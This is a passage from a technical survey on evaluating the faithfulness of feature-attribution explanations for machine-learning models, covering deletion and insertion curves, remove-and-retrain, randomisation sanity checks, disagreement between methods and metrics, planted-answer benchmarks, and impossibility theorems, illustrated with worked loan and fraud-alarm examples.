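Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that evaluators should separate faithfulness (whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning) from plausibility (whether it convinces people), because an explanation can have either without the other. For example, a second program trained on explanations that people wrote will produce fluent reasons for a model's outputs, whether or not those reasons affected the outputs.

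Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not rate faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also oppose comparing an explanation with the evidence a person would have used, because a model may go wrong by using other evidence, and a faithful explanation has to reveal that. They make no exception for models that are supposedly interpretable by design, since attention had that reputation too before the 2019 dispute.

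They also reject users' success at a task as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would find the punctuation unconvincing, distrust those answers and make better decisions, even though every explanation misreports what the classifier relied on. The scenario is artificial, but any correlation between how convincing explanations look and how often the model is right would have some of the same effect. A study could therefore show that explanations help lawyers find discriminatory refusals without showing that the explanations are faithful.

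Looking at the explanation doesn't show whether it is true to the model either. For images, a feature attribution is usually a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its contribution. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "bird" and the heatmap highlights the bird. The classifier may have used the bird, and the method may have reported this correctly. Or the classifier may have used the branches, while the method highlighted the bird because birds have sharp outlines. In the second case both the classifier and the method are at fault, but the heatmap looks the same. If the heatmap highlights the branches, the viewer, like the loan officer with the postcode, can't tell whether the classifier or the method is at fault. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate all four combinations.

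*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps from popular explanation methods with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output, even though an edge detector uses no model or training data.

### Removing features and keeping features

Most tests of faithfulness therefore change the input and watch the output. For a deletion curve, an evaluator ranks the features by their attribution and replaces them, highest first, with a baseline input, such as zero or the average. After each replacement the evaluator runs the model again and plots the output. An insertion curve starts from the baseline, often a blurred copy of the image, and puts the features back in the same order. If there are $n$ features, $x_{-k}$ is the input without its top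 $k$ features, and $x_{+k}$ is the baseline with only those $k$ restored, the two scores are the average heights of the curves:

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f(x_{-k}), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f(x_{+k}).$$

If a ranking is faithful, the model's output should fall early during deletion, which gives a low score, and rise early during insertion, which gives a high score.

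Gipiškis and Kurasova use the deletion score as the worked example for their documentation card. They list the assumptions that masking the top features of a faithful explanation will degrade the model's performance, and that the baseline is meaningful and does not break the model artificially. They also report that the score is very sensitive to the choice of baseline. Even this card is unclear about whether a high or low score is better. It says that a method scores high if it makes the model's confidence collapse, but a collapse makes the area under the curve small.

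For text, researchers usually test a set of highlighted words $r$ instead of a full ranking. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output drops without those words, and sufficiency how much it drops when only those words remain:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being negative. Without the highlighted words, the probability falls to 0.30, and with only those words, it is 0.90. Comprehensiveness is then 0.65, where higher is better, and sufficiency is 0.05, where lower is better.

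Jacovi and Goldberg trace such tests to the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. They call this the linearity assumption but don't endorse it, and it can fail even for very simple functions.

### One function, three answers

The model $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ outputs the larger of two numbers. The input is (1, 1), the baseline input is (0, 0), and the output is 1. This is like a fraud alarm that goes off when either of two warning signs is present. If both are present, how much did each contribute to the alarm?

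A removal test replaces one feature at a time. Replacing $x_1$ leaves the output at $\max(0, 1) = 1$, so $x_1$ scores 0, and so does $x_2$ by the same calculation. A keep-only test starts from the baseline and restores one feature. Restoring $x_1$ alone gives $\max(1, 0) = 1$, the full output, so $x_1$ scores 1, and so does $x_2$.

Many attribution methods follow a further rule, that the attributions must add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input:

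$$a_1 + a_2 = f(1,1) - f(0,0) = 1.$$

This rule rejects both answers, because (0, 0) adds up to 0 and (1, 1) adds up to 2. It accepts (0.5, 0.5), which is the Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint result that comes from game theory. The Shapley value adds the features one by one in every possible order and averages what each contributes on entering. Here $x_1$ contributes 1 if it enters first and 0 if it enters second:

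$$a_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1,1) - f(0,1)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.5.$$

With two features, then, the Shapley value is simply the average of the keep-only score and the removal score.

| Question | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far does the output fall without this feature? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How far does the output rise with only this feature? | 1 | 1 | 2 |
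| What is this feature's share of the change (Shapley value)? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The sum rule also accepts (1, 0) and (3, −2). Excluding (1, 0) requires another rule, such as giving equal shares to features with interchangeable roles. The deletion and insertion curves don't help, because every ranking gets the same two scores. The curves are the same whichever feature comes first: 1, 1, 0 for deletion and 0, 1, 1 for insertion.

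The explanation (1, 0) may not even be wrong. A programmer could write the function as "if $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, return $x_1$, otherwise return $x_2$". On the input (1, 1) this program returns $x_1$, so (1, 0) is arguably a fair account of what it did. Another programmer could write $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + |x_1 - x_2|)$, which treats the two numbers alike. The programs give the same output for every input, so no test that only changes inputs and reads outputs can distinguish them. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much work on faithfulness relies on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which is false for these two programs.

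Removing features tests whether they were necessary, keeping only those features tests whether they were sufficient, and the sum rule requires the credit to add up. For the alarm, the three have different correct answers: neither sign was necessary, either was sufficient, and an equal split is a reasonable way to share the credit. All three are called faithfulness, so a researcher who accepts the strict definition of explanation must still choose among them. Disagreement over what an explanation is therefore cannot be the whole reason the metrics conflict. The choice can depend on the explanation's purpose. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest that when deletion and insertion scores conflict, deletion should take priority if the user must know which features the model cannot do without, as in a safety audit.

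### Unnatural inputs and retraining

Removing features creates inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph with grey holes in it. Similarly, a loan application with zero debt and one missed payment may resemble very few of the bank's closed loans. If the output drops, the model may have lost evidence it relied on, or the drop may only reflect how unusual the input is. An attribution method could therefore score well by picking the pixels whose removal looks most unnatural, a gaming risk that Gipiškis and Kurasova note.

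Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. Their network had an accuracy of 76.68% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

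Their proposed repair, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Use the trained network to compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top $t$ percent of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution method.

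In symbols, the score is the share of altered test images that the new network classifies correctly,

$$\text{ROAR}(t) = \Pr\big[f_{\text{new}}(x_{-t}) = y\big],$$

where $y$ is the correct label. Hooker and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information, and a ranking that was exactly wrong. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve useless features were gone. Few metrics come with a check like this.

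Hooker and colleagues then evaluated 18 attribution methods and variants on three collections of photographs, at five levels of removal with five networks each, or about 1,350 training runs. The comparison included a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which depends on the network. Three well-known methods did worse than the random ranking on every collection and at every level. They were plain gradients, Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients on the way from a baseline to the input) and guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals while computing the gradient). Averaging a method's output over noisy copies of the image, known as SmoothGrad, did not help. Variants that squared the values before averaging them, or took their variance, far outperformed the random ranking. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why, but noticed that these variants tended to remove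 whole objects.

They also ran the reverse test, keeping the top pixels and removing the rest before retraining, and this time all the methods scored within a narrow range. Tests of necessity and sufficiency can therefore give different results in real networks, as they did in the alarm example. A method can also pass the accounting test and do poorly when tested for necessity. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found this for Integrated Gradients, which obeys the sum rule but scored poorly on ROAR.

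Later work found problems with ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) introduced an attribution method that scored slightly lower on ROAR than two others with smoother heatmaps. Smoothing its heatmaps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; updated results presented at a 2026 workshop) tested the effect of smoothing systematically by blurring finished heatmaps without consulting the network or the image. Such blurring cannot add information about the network, yet one type improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74.

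The likely reason is the shape of the removed area. Song and colleagues removed half the pixels from photographs of birds at random, either scattered over the picture or in a single rectangle, without using any information from a network. Retrained networks were 71% accurate when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% accurate when they formed a rectangle. A rectangle can remove an entire head or wing, while scattered gaps leave every part partly visible. Across unblurred heatmaps, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in scores, depending on the image collection and the share of pixels removed. Part of the squared variants' 2018 lead may therefore come from the shape of the areas they highlight, since they tend to highlight whole objects.

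Song and colleagues also constructed a case in which an uninformative explanation gets a better ROAR score than an informative one. The data have two random binary features, and the label equals the first. An attribution points to whichever feature the model treats as important, so it reveals something about the model. If a processing step makes the attribution always point to the first feature, it no longer carries any information about the model, but its ROAR score improves because removing that feature always removes all information about the label. They recommend reporting the smoothness of heatmaps alongside ROAR scores. Their experiments cover only images, where neighbouring pixels are related, and the effect may differ for text or tables.

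A more basic objection is that ROAR tests new networks rather than the one that needed explaining. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels very likely mattered to the original network as well. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the score as more an indicator of the dataset's key features. Suppose the bank's network relies on postcodes and an attribution correctly shows this. A new network trained without postcodes might predict repayment equally well from income, and the correct attribution would then get a bad score.

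Other repairs try to make the removal itself less disruptive:

- One can fill the gap with a blurred copy of the region, or have a generative model paint in something realistic. This assumes that the filling looks natural to the network and doesn't bring back the evidence that was supposed to go.
- ROAD, a 2022 variant of ROAR, changes how pixels are removed because the shape of the gap can give away the class. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already pointed out that the positions of missing pixels give a retrained network additional cues. ROAD assumes that hiding this leak removes the main distortion, but in Song and colleagues' tests blurring improved its scores in 76 and 78 of 81 comparisons.
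- F-Fidelity, a 2025 framework by Zheng and colleagues that Song and colleagues cite, fine-tunes the network on randomly masked inputs, so that it gets used to gaps before anyone tests an explanation. This is gentler than training from scratch, but it assumes that the fine-tuned network still relies on the same features as the original.

### Correlated features

When two features carry the same information, the model can use either one if the other is removed, so the removal test may give both a score near zero. The alarm was an extreme case of this. Photographs contain a lot of redundancy, which is probably why a network trained on a random tenth of the pixels could still reach 63.53% accuracy. Gipiškis and Kurasova list correlated features as a known failure of the deletion score, because a good explanation may score badly while a redundant feature remains.

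Retraining doesn't solve the problem of redundant features and may make it worse, because the new network can learn to rely on whichever ones remain. Hooker and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy at many levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop, which would mark the removal of the last feature in a redundant group. This assumes that the attribution ranks the whole group near the top. An attribution that correctly ranks one of two duplicate features near the top but puts the other last produces no early drop.

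The Shapley value divides credit among redundant features, as it did for the alarm. Calculating it requires the model's output for every subset of features. The four facts on a loan application have 16 subsets, but a photograph has far too many to compute, so in practice researchers have to estimate the value from a sample. Most of these subsets are unnatural, partly empty inputs, and the calculation assumes that the model's outputs on them are meaningful.

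Fixing one defect can make the other worse. Suppose missed payments and high debt nearly always occur together at the bank, and an evaluator wants to remove the debt from an application with several missed payments. Filling in the average debt creates a combination that rarely occurs. Filling in a debt that is realistic given the missed payments puts a high value back, so the application barely changes. When features are strongly correlated, an evaluator cannot remove the information in one feature and keep the inputs realistic. Someone has to decide whether the explanation should describe how the model responds to any combination of inputs or only to combinations that occur.

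### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues avoided altered inputs by altering the model. They replaced a network's learned weights $\theta$ with random ones $\theta'$ and measured how similar the two heatmaps for the same image were:

$$\text{similarity}\big(E(x; \theta),\, E(x; \theta')\big).$$

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tests whether a method's heatmaps change when a network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that hardly changes can't depend much on what the original network learned. One version of the test randomises the layers cumulatively, from the output down to the input, and another randomises one layer at a time. The paper also trains networks on data with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. If a method's heatmaps for CT scans stay the same when the network is trained on randomly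 assigned diagnoses, they don't explain the relationship between scans and diagnoses.

Plain gradients passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heatmaps from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps hardly changed however much of the network was randomized. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled, so the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost immediately when signs were included.

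The experiment was strong evidence against judging heatmaps by eye. *Position*, by Moshkovitz and colleagues, found that 38.2% of surveyed practitioners relied on sanity checks of some kind. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the image test and again found that every method that doesn't modify the gradient computation was sensitive to random weights. Other researchers questioned what failing such a test means.

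Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed such failures to the choice of task. If a picture contains only a centred digit, even a random network may respond mostly to the digit, which is also the right thing to highlight. The heatmaps for the trained and random networks then look alike through no flaw in the method. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network had to ignore part of the picture. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained ones, so it passed. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that an explanation must depend on the model, but they doubt that the test, even done carefully, is demanding enough to distinguish between methods.

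Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made two further objections. The first concerns noise. Adebayo and colleagues' measures include SSIM, a standard index of how similar two images look, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two heatmaps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both heatmaps are independent random noise, the covariance is zero and the factor nearly vanishes, which is an excellent result. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise each time would pass. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may help to explain why they did so well.

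The other objection is that randomising from the output downwards leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers can't either, and a faithful heatmap has to leave the lake blank before and after the later layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues randomised the later layers of an image network and found that the heatmaps still marked the outline of a fish and still ignored the lake. Some similarity between the heatmaps is therefore correct, and only a less faithful method could score better. They also compared the results with a removal test that used blurred patches, in which guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, despite doing badly when the weights are random. Different tests have therefore found guided backpropagation insensitive to the model, sensitive to it, worse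 than random, and better than its main rivals.

Researchers still use the randomisation test in 2026, and several have adjusted it. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' work and reports two other measures. Dropping SSIM assumes that the index is at fault, but pure noise would also get a near-perfect score on rank correlation, one of the two measures reported instead. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) keeps the test as a complementary diagnostic. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests an image classifier with built-in explanations, shows how much the result depends on the measure. After full randomisation, the built-in heatmap had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which looks like a clear failure, but the overlap between the top 10% of image patches was 0.109, about what chance would give, which looks like a pass. Cosine is a poor measure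 for smooth heatmaps without negative values because any two of them, as vectors, point in roughly the same direction.

*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the randomization check. Its heatmaps still had a correlation of 0.81 with the originals after the classifier and the last block of layers were randomized. The correlation fell to 0.32 or less once earlier blocks were randomized too. *FedXCrop* infers that low-level image structure determines much of the heatmap, regardless of what the classifier learned. That may be right, but Binder and colleagues' argument implies that a faithful method could show the same pattern, because most of the trained network was still intact when the correlation was 0.81. The check also covered only 40 images.

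Randomisation checks are easier to defend as a way to rule out explanation methods than as a way to score them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, and Binder and colleagues' argument suggests that they are necessary only if they allow for the similarity that a faithful method should show.

Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that pass-or-fail verdicts were unproductive. They called strict faithfulness a "unicorn" because an explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find an input where the two differ. They called for degrees of faithfulness, stated for a particular model and task or for a particular range of inputs. The bank might then learn that its attributions are reliable for ordinary applications but unreliable for people with high incomes and many missed payments. They left the formal definition of such a grade to others.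 That definition will have to specify the baseline input, the way of filling gaps and the measure of similarity, since changing any of these can reverse the result.

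## Checking metrics when the right explanation is unknown

To find out which baseline or similarity measure gives the right verdict, an evaluator would want a case where the correct explanation is already known. This is circular, because a bank that already had the correct explanation of the 0.46 would not need an attribution method.

Validating a metric need not be circular, because the correct answer may be known in some cases even if it is unknown in others. A hospital can validate a cheap blood test against biopsies in a few hundred patients and then use the blood test on everyone else. XAI researchers have no known correct explanation of an ordinary trained network to check against, so they instead compare explanations or metrics with one another to look for agreement, build data or models whose workings they know, or prove theorems about what an attribution can reveal.

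### Methods that contradict each other

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought that the sizes of the attributions were not comparable across methods. They compared the top features, their order and their signs instead. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

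Krishna and colleagues turned these remarks into six measures of agreement. The simplest compares the top $k$ features of two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}.$$

The first method divided the refused applicant's −0.18 into −0.12 for debt, −0.07 for the missed payment, +0.03 for income and −0.02 for the years in her job. Suppose a second method divides it into −0.09 for the missed payment, −0.08 for debt, −0.03 for income and +0.02 for the years in her job. The first four measures below use each method's three features with the largest contributions, ignoring sign, and the last two use all four features.

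| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top threes | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Those that also have the same position (income) | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Those that have the same sign (debt, missed payment) | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same position and the same sign | 0/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0.80 |
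| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same relative order | 5/6 |

The same two explanations therefore agree completely or not at all, depending on the measure.

The team then compared six methods on real data. Four use gradients: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. The other two are LIME, which alters the input many times and fits a small linear model to the outputs, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values in a similar way. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, so the features one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 over the top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP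 was 0.90 when the features were large segments of the image, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, was 0.001.

Some of these measures need to be compared with the score expected by chance. For COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues looked at the top five of only seven features. Two random selections of five share 71% of their features on average, but two random rankings have the same feature in a given position only 14% of the time. Feature agreement would therefore be higher than rank agreement even if the methods ranked features at random.

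In a separate study of how practitioners choose between conflicting explanations, 25 researchers and engineers compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was on offer and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, another third were that the explanation matched intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Matching intuition is a test of plausibility, which is weak evidence of faithfulness. The paper also reports that 86% resolve disagreements by arbitrary heuristics or don't know how to resolve them, but only 14 people answered this question. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two would use a fidelity metric.

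### Metrics that contradict each other

Anyone who uses a metric has to choose one first, and metrics for the same property also disagree. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a large comparison of 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics for computer vision. It covers photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with 7,560 combinations and 378,000 scores in total. The metrics measure faithfulness, robustness (stability under small changes) or complexity. Klein and colleagues compared ranks because, as they put it, the raw scores "have no semantic meaning".

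For each explanation method, they tested whether the ranks it got from the metrics in a group varied significantly less than random ranks. On images, the ranks usually did for KernelSHAP and for two methods that combine SHAP with gradients. For four other methods, including gradient times input and occlusion (covering parts of the image), they did in only about 27% of cases. The ranks in the other 73% weren't necessarily random, because a group has only three to eleven metrics, and a test on so few ranks can easily miss moderate agreement. But the disagreement was about equally large across datasets and types of network, so an unlucky choice of network can't explain it.

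The complexity metrics were an exception, since they agreed almost perfectly. But they rated Grad-CAM and attention maps as more complex than other heatmaps, although these maps look more compact and less noisy. Klein and colleagues noticed that all three metrics treat every pixel separately, so one solid patch counts as many parts. They suspect this does little harm on the tiny images for which researchers first proposed the metrics, but makes the metrics fail on larger ones. If they are right, the metrics agreed because they had the same flaw.

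### Why agreement is weak evidence

Agreement between attribution methods is good evidence when their errors are independent, but the methods are often closely related. SmoothGrad is an average of plain gradients, and Krishna and colleagues found that the two consistently agreed on the COMPAS dataset. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input also agreed with each other, but methods from one pair disagreed with methods from the other. The result of a majority vote would therefore depend mainly on how many methods of each kind it included.

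*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert et al., 2023) compared 14 metrics and found some so highly correlated that they may be redundant. It also included three dummy methods, such as random heatmaps, which exposed limitations in how the metrics rank methods. Dummy methods are a useful control because it is much easier to make an explanation that is certainly uninformative than one that is certainly correct. But a metric that ranks random heatmaps last may still rank the real methods in the wrong order.

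Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanation methods as something to control during training. A model trained this way may be easier to explain, for instance because it is closer to linear, but the agreement doesn't show that it is, because the model was trained to produce agreement.

Nor is disagreement proof of error, since each of the three conflicting answers for the fraud alarm was correct for its own question.

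Software has made the comparisons easier to repeat, because two teams that share an implementation can at least be sure they are running the same procedure. The review by Dembinsky and colleagues lists 27 metrics in Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, grouped under faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axioms. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) added MetaQuantus, which tests the metrics themselves without a known correct explanation. It makes small changes to the input or the model and checks whether a metric's scores and rankings stay roughly the same. Then it makes disruptive changes and checks whether the scores and rankings change.

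A metric that fails either check is unreliable, and the checks can help an evaluator choose the metric's settings. But a metric can pass both and still measure the wrong thing. The smoothness of a heatmap might pass, because it hardly changes with slight noise and may change a good deal when someone scrambles the network. Yet Song and colleagues found with ROAR that rewarding smoothness can be a mistake.

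### Planted answers

Researchers can avoid relying on agreement between explanations by constructing a case with a known answer. They can generate data whose labels depend only on chosen features, or use a model simple enough to read directly. They also plant behaviours in large language models for this purpose. OpenXAI, a benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses both simple models and generated data. Its generator draws data in clusters and sets which features matter in each one. The benchmark also scores attributions against the coefficients of a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Dembinsky and colleagues list 11 metrics for OpenXAI, covering faithfulness and stability. Six of them are Krishna and colleagues' agreement measures, used here to compare an explanation with the known answer instead of with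 a second explanation.

Testing explanation methods on models whose correct explanations are known has exposed faults that other metrics miss. Riccardo Guidotti ran such tests on models with known rules and weights, and *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* summarises the results. Rule-based methods failed to recover all the features in the rules as the number of features grew, and feature-importance methods overlooked relevant features or gave them the wrong weights. Guidotti concluded that focusing on high fidelity, meaning agreement with the model's outputs, can be misleading. If a method fails in a simple case with a known answer, anyone using it in a harder case should have to justify that choice.

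Even when a model is simple enough to read directly, the right explanation can depend on the question. Suppose a linear score has a weight of −0.3 on debt and −0.2 on missed payments, both measured in standard deviations from the average. An applicant has exactly average debt but is two standard deviations above average on missed payments. Debt matters more if importance means the size of the coefficient. But debt contributes 0 to the difference between this applicant's score and the average applicant's, while missed payments contribute −0.4. If a benchmark treats the coefficients as the correct answer, plain gradients rank the features perfectly, because the gradients of a linear model are its coefficients. Shapley values would get the order wrong on that benchmark, even though they correctly measure each feature's contribution to the difference from the average applicant.

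Another weakness of planting answers in data is that the model may not learn them. A network can reach high accuracy through a shortcut that the designer overlooked, and an attribution that reveals the shortcut then scores badly. A feature that the designer considers irrelevant can also improve the model's predictions. Suppose repayment depends only on purchasing power, and the bank records income and local prices. Local prices may be unrelated to repayment on their own, but a good model still uses them to adjust income. Whether they belong in the correct explanation depends on whether the explanation is about the data or the model.

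Would a method that does well on planted cases also do well on an ordinary trained network? The available evidence gives reasons for doubt:

- Krishna and colleagues found as much or more disagreement on neural networks as on logistic regressions. They also found more on data with many features, so small and simple models probably make the methods look better than they are.
- The complexity metrics apparently stopped working between small images and larger ones.
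- Klein and colleagues found no substantial gain in faithfulness from SmoothGrad or its variance-based relative. In Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, the variance-based version had far outperformed the basic methods.

The last two comparisons use ordinary networks and data, where one might expect results to carry over more easily than from a planted case. Success in a planted case is therefore some evidence for a method, and that evidence is stronger the more closely the planted model resembles the one in use.

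Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, raise a similar concern about moving tests from images and text to tables, such as the bank's. Many of the tests come from image research, and earlier experiments that they cite found that fidelity results on tables often change with the test's settings. The results may then reflect the test more than the explanation. Pixels all have the same scale, but a loan file may combine euros, years and a type of employment, so the evaluator has to decide how many euros of debt correspond to one more year in a job. "Self-employed" and "civil servant" also have no average to use as a baseline. Velmurugan and colleagues used 65 papers on explanations for tabular data to derive 20 criteria and guidelines for when to apply each. These guidelines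 can make the evaluator's choices explicit, but the choices still have to be justified.

### Why an attribution can be no better than a guess

Theorems have the advantage of covering every model of a given kind. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail to improve on random guessing about how a model behaves. Their theorem covers questions such as whether slightly less debt would raise an applicant's score (recourse) and whether the model responds to a suspicious feature, such as postcode, near a given input.

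The reason is that these attributions compare the score at the input with scores at the baseline, while the question concerns what happens just beside the input. For a model that adds up a separate function $h_j$ for each feature, SHAP's attribution for feature $j$ is

$$a_j = h_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[h_j(X_j)],$$

the feature's effect at its actual value minus its average effect over the baseline data. Suppose this is −0.12 for the applicant's debt of €14,000. In one network, her score rises steadily as her debt falls. In another, it first drops between €14,000 and €13,000 and then rises, and the network's treatment of other debts brings the average to the same figure. SHAP gives −0.12 in both cases, but paying off €1,000 helps her with the first network and hurts her with the second.

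The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions obey the sum rule, measured from the model's average output over the baseline. It is linear if, roughly, its attributions for a sum of simpler models are the sums of its attributions for each one. The theorem also requires that the models come from a moderately rich class, as neural networks easily do, and that the question concern a region around the input that leaves out enough of the baseline.

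Let $F_1$ be the models for which the true answer is yes and $F_0$ those for which it is no. A test $h$ reads the attribution $\Phi(f, x)$ and answers yes with some probability. Then every such test satisfies

$$\inf_{f \in F_1} h(\Phi(f,x)) + \inf_{f \in F_0} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f,x))\big] \le 1.$$

The first term is the worst-case chance of correctly answering yes, and the second is the worst-case chance of correctly answering no. If two models have opposite answers but the same attribution $a$, the test must answer yes with the same probability $h(a)$ for both, so the sum is at most $h(a) + (1 - h(a)) = 1$. Most of the proof consists of showing that such pairs exist. A person who ignores the attribution and answers yes with probability $p$ also gets $p + (1 - p) = 1$, so no test can do better than this guessing.

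This is a worst-case result, and a bank's network may not behave like the awkward member of the pair. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where the slope is the same everywhere, and it doesn't rule out using gradients to study how a model behaves very close to the input. SHAP can still be used to divide the difference from the average among the features. Anyone with access to the network can also enter a debt of €13,000 and read off the score. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once the task is defined, such repeated runs can outperform more complex attribution methods.

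What someone may assume about the model also matters, as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows for gradients. If the model could be any polynomial, knowing its gradient at one input reveals nothing about its classifications elsewhere, because some polynomial has that gradient and fits any labels at the other points. The gradient does become informative if it is bounded and can't change too fast. If the output has slope $s > 0$ in some direction and the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, a step of length $\lambda$ raises the output by at least

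$$s\lambda - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\lambda^2,$$

which is positive for any step shorter than $2s/\beta$. A bank could promise the applicant an improvement on this basis, but it would first need a trustworthy value of $\beta$ for its network.

### No best explanation for every region

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer an explanation of why methods disagree. They show that eight popular methods, including all six from the disagreement experiments, do the same thing in different regions. Each fits a simple model $g$, usually linear, to the network $f$ around an input $x_0$:

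$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\, \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi),$$

where $Z$ is a way of varying the input and $\ell$ measures the mismatch. Plain gradients use the immediate surroundings of the input, SmoothGrad a cloud of noisy copies, and Integrated Gradients scaled-down versions of the input. LIME and KernelSHAP use versions with some features switched off. Two of these methods can therefore contradict each other while each describes its own region correctly. The framework does not cover guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM or DeepLIFT, so it can't account for every disagreement.

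Their "no free lunch" theorem states that no explanation is good everywhere unless the network is as simple as the explanation. Let $d(f, G)$ be the worst error, over all inputs, of the simple model in $G$ that best approximates the network $f$. However well an explanation fits one region, its worst error in some other region is at least $d(f, G)$.

For example, let $f(x) = |x|$ for inputs from −1 to 1. The gradient at 0.5 gives the explanation $g(x) = x$, which is exactly right for all positive inputs. At −1, however, the explanation gives −1 and the function gives 1, an error of 2. The best straight line, the constant 0.5, has a maximum error of 0.5, so $d(f, G) = 0.5$. The explanation's error at −1 is four times this value, which is consistent with the theorem.

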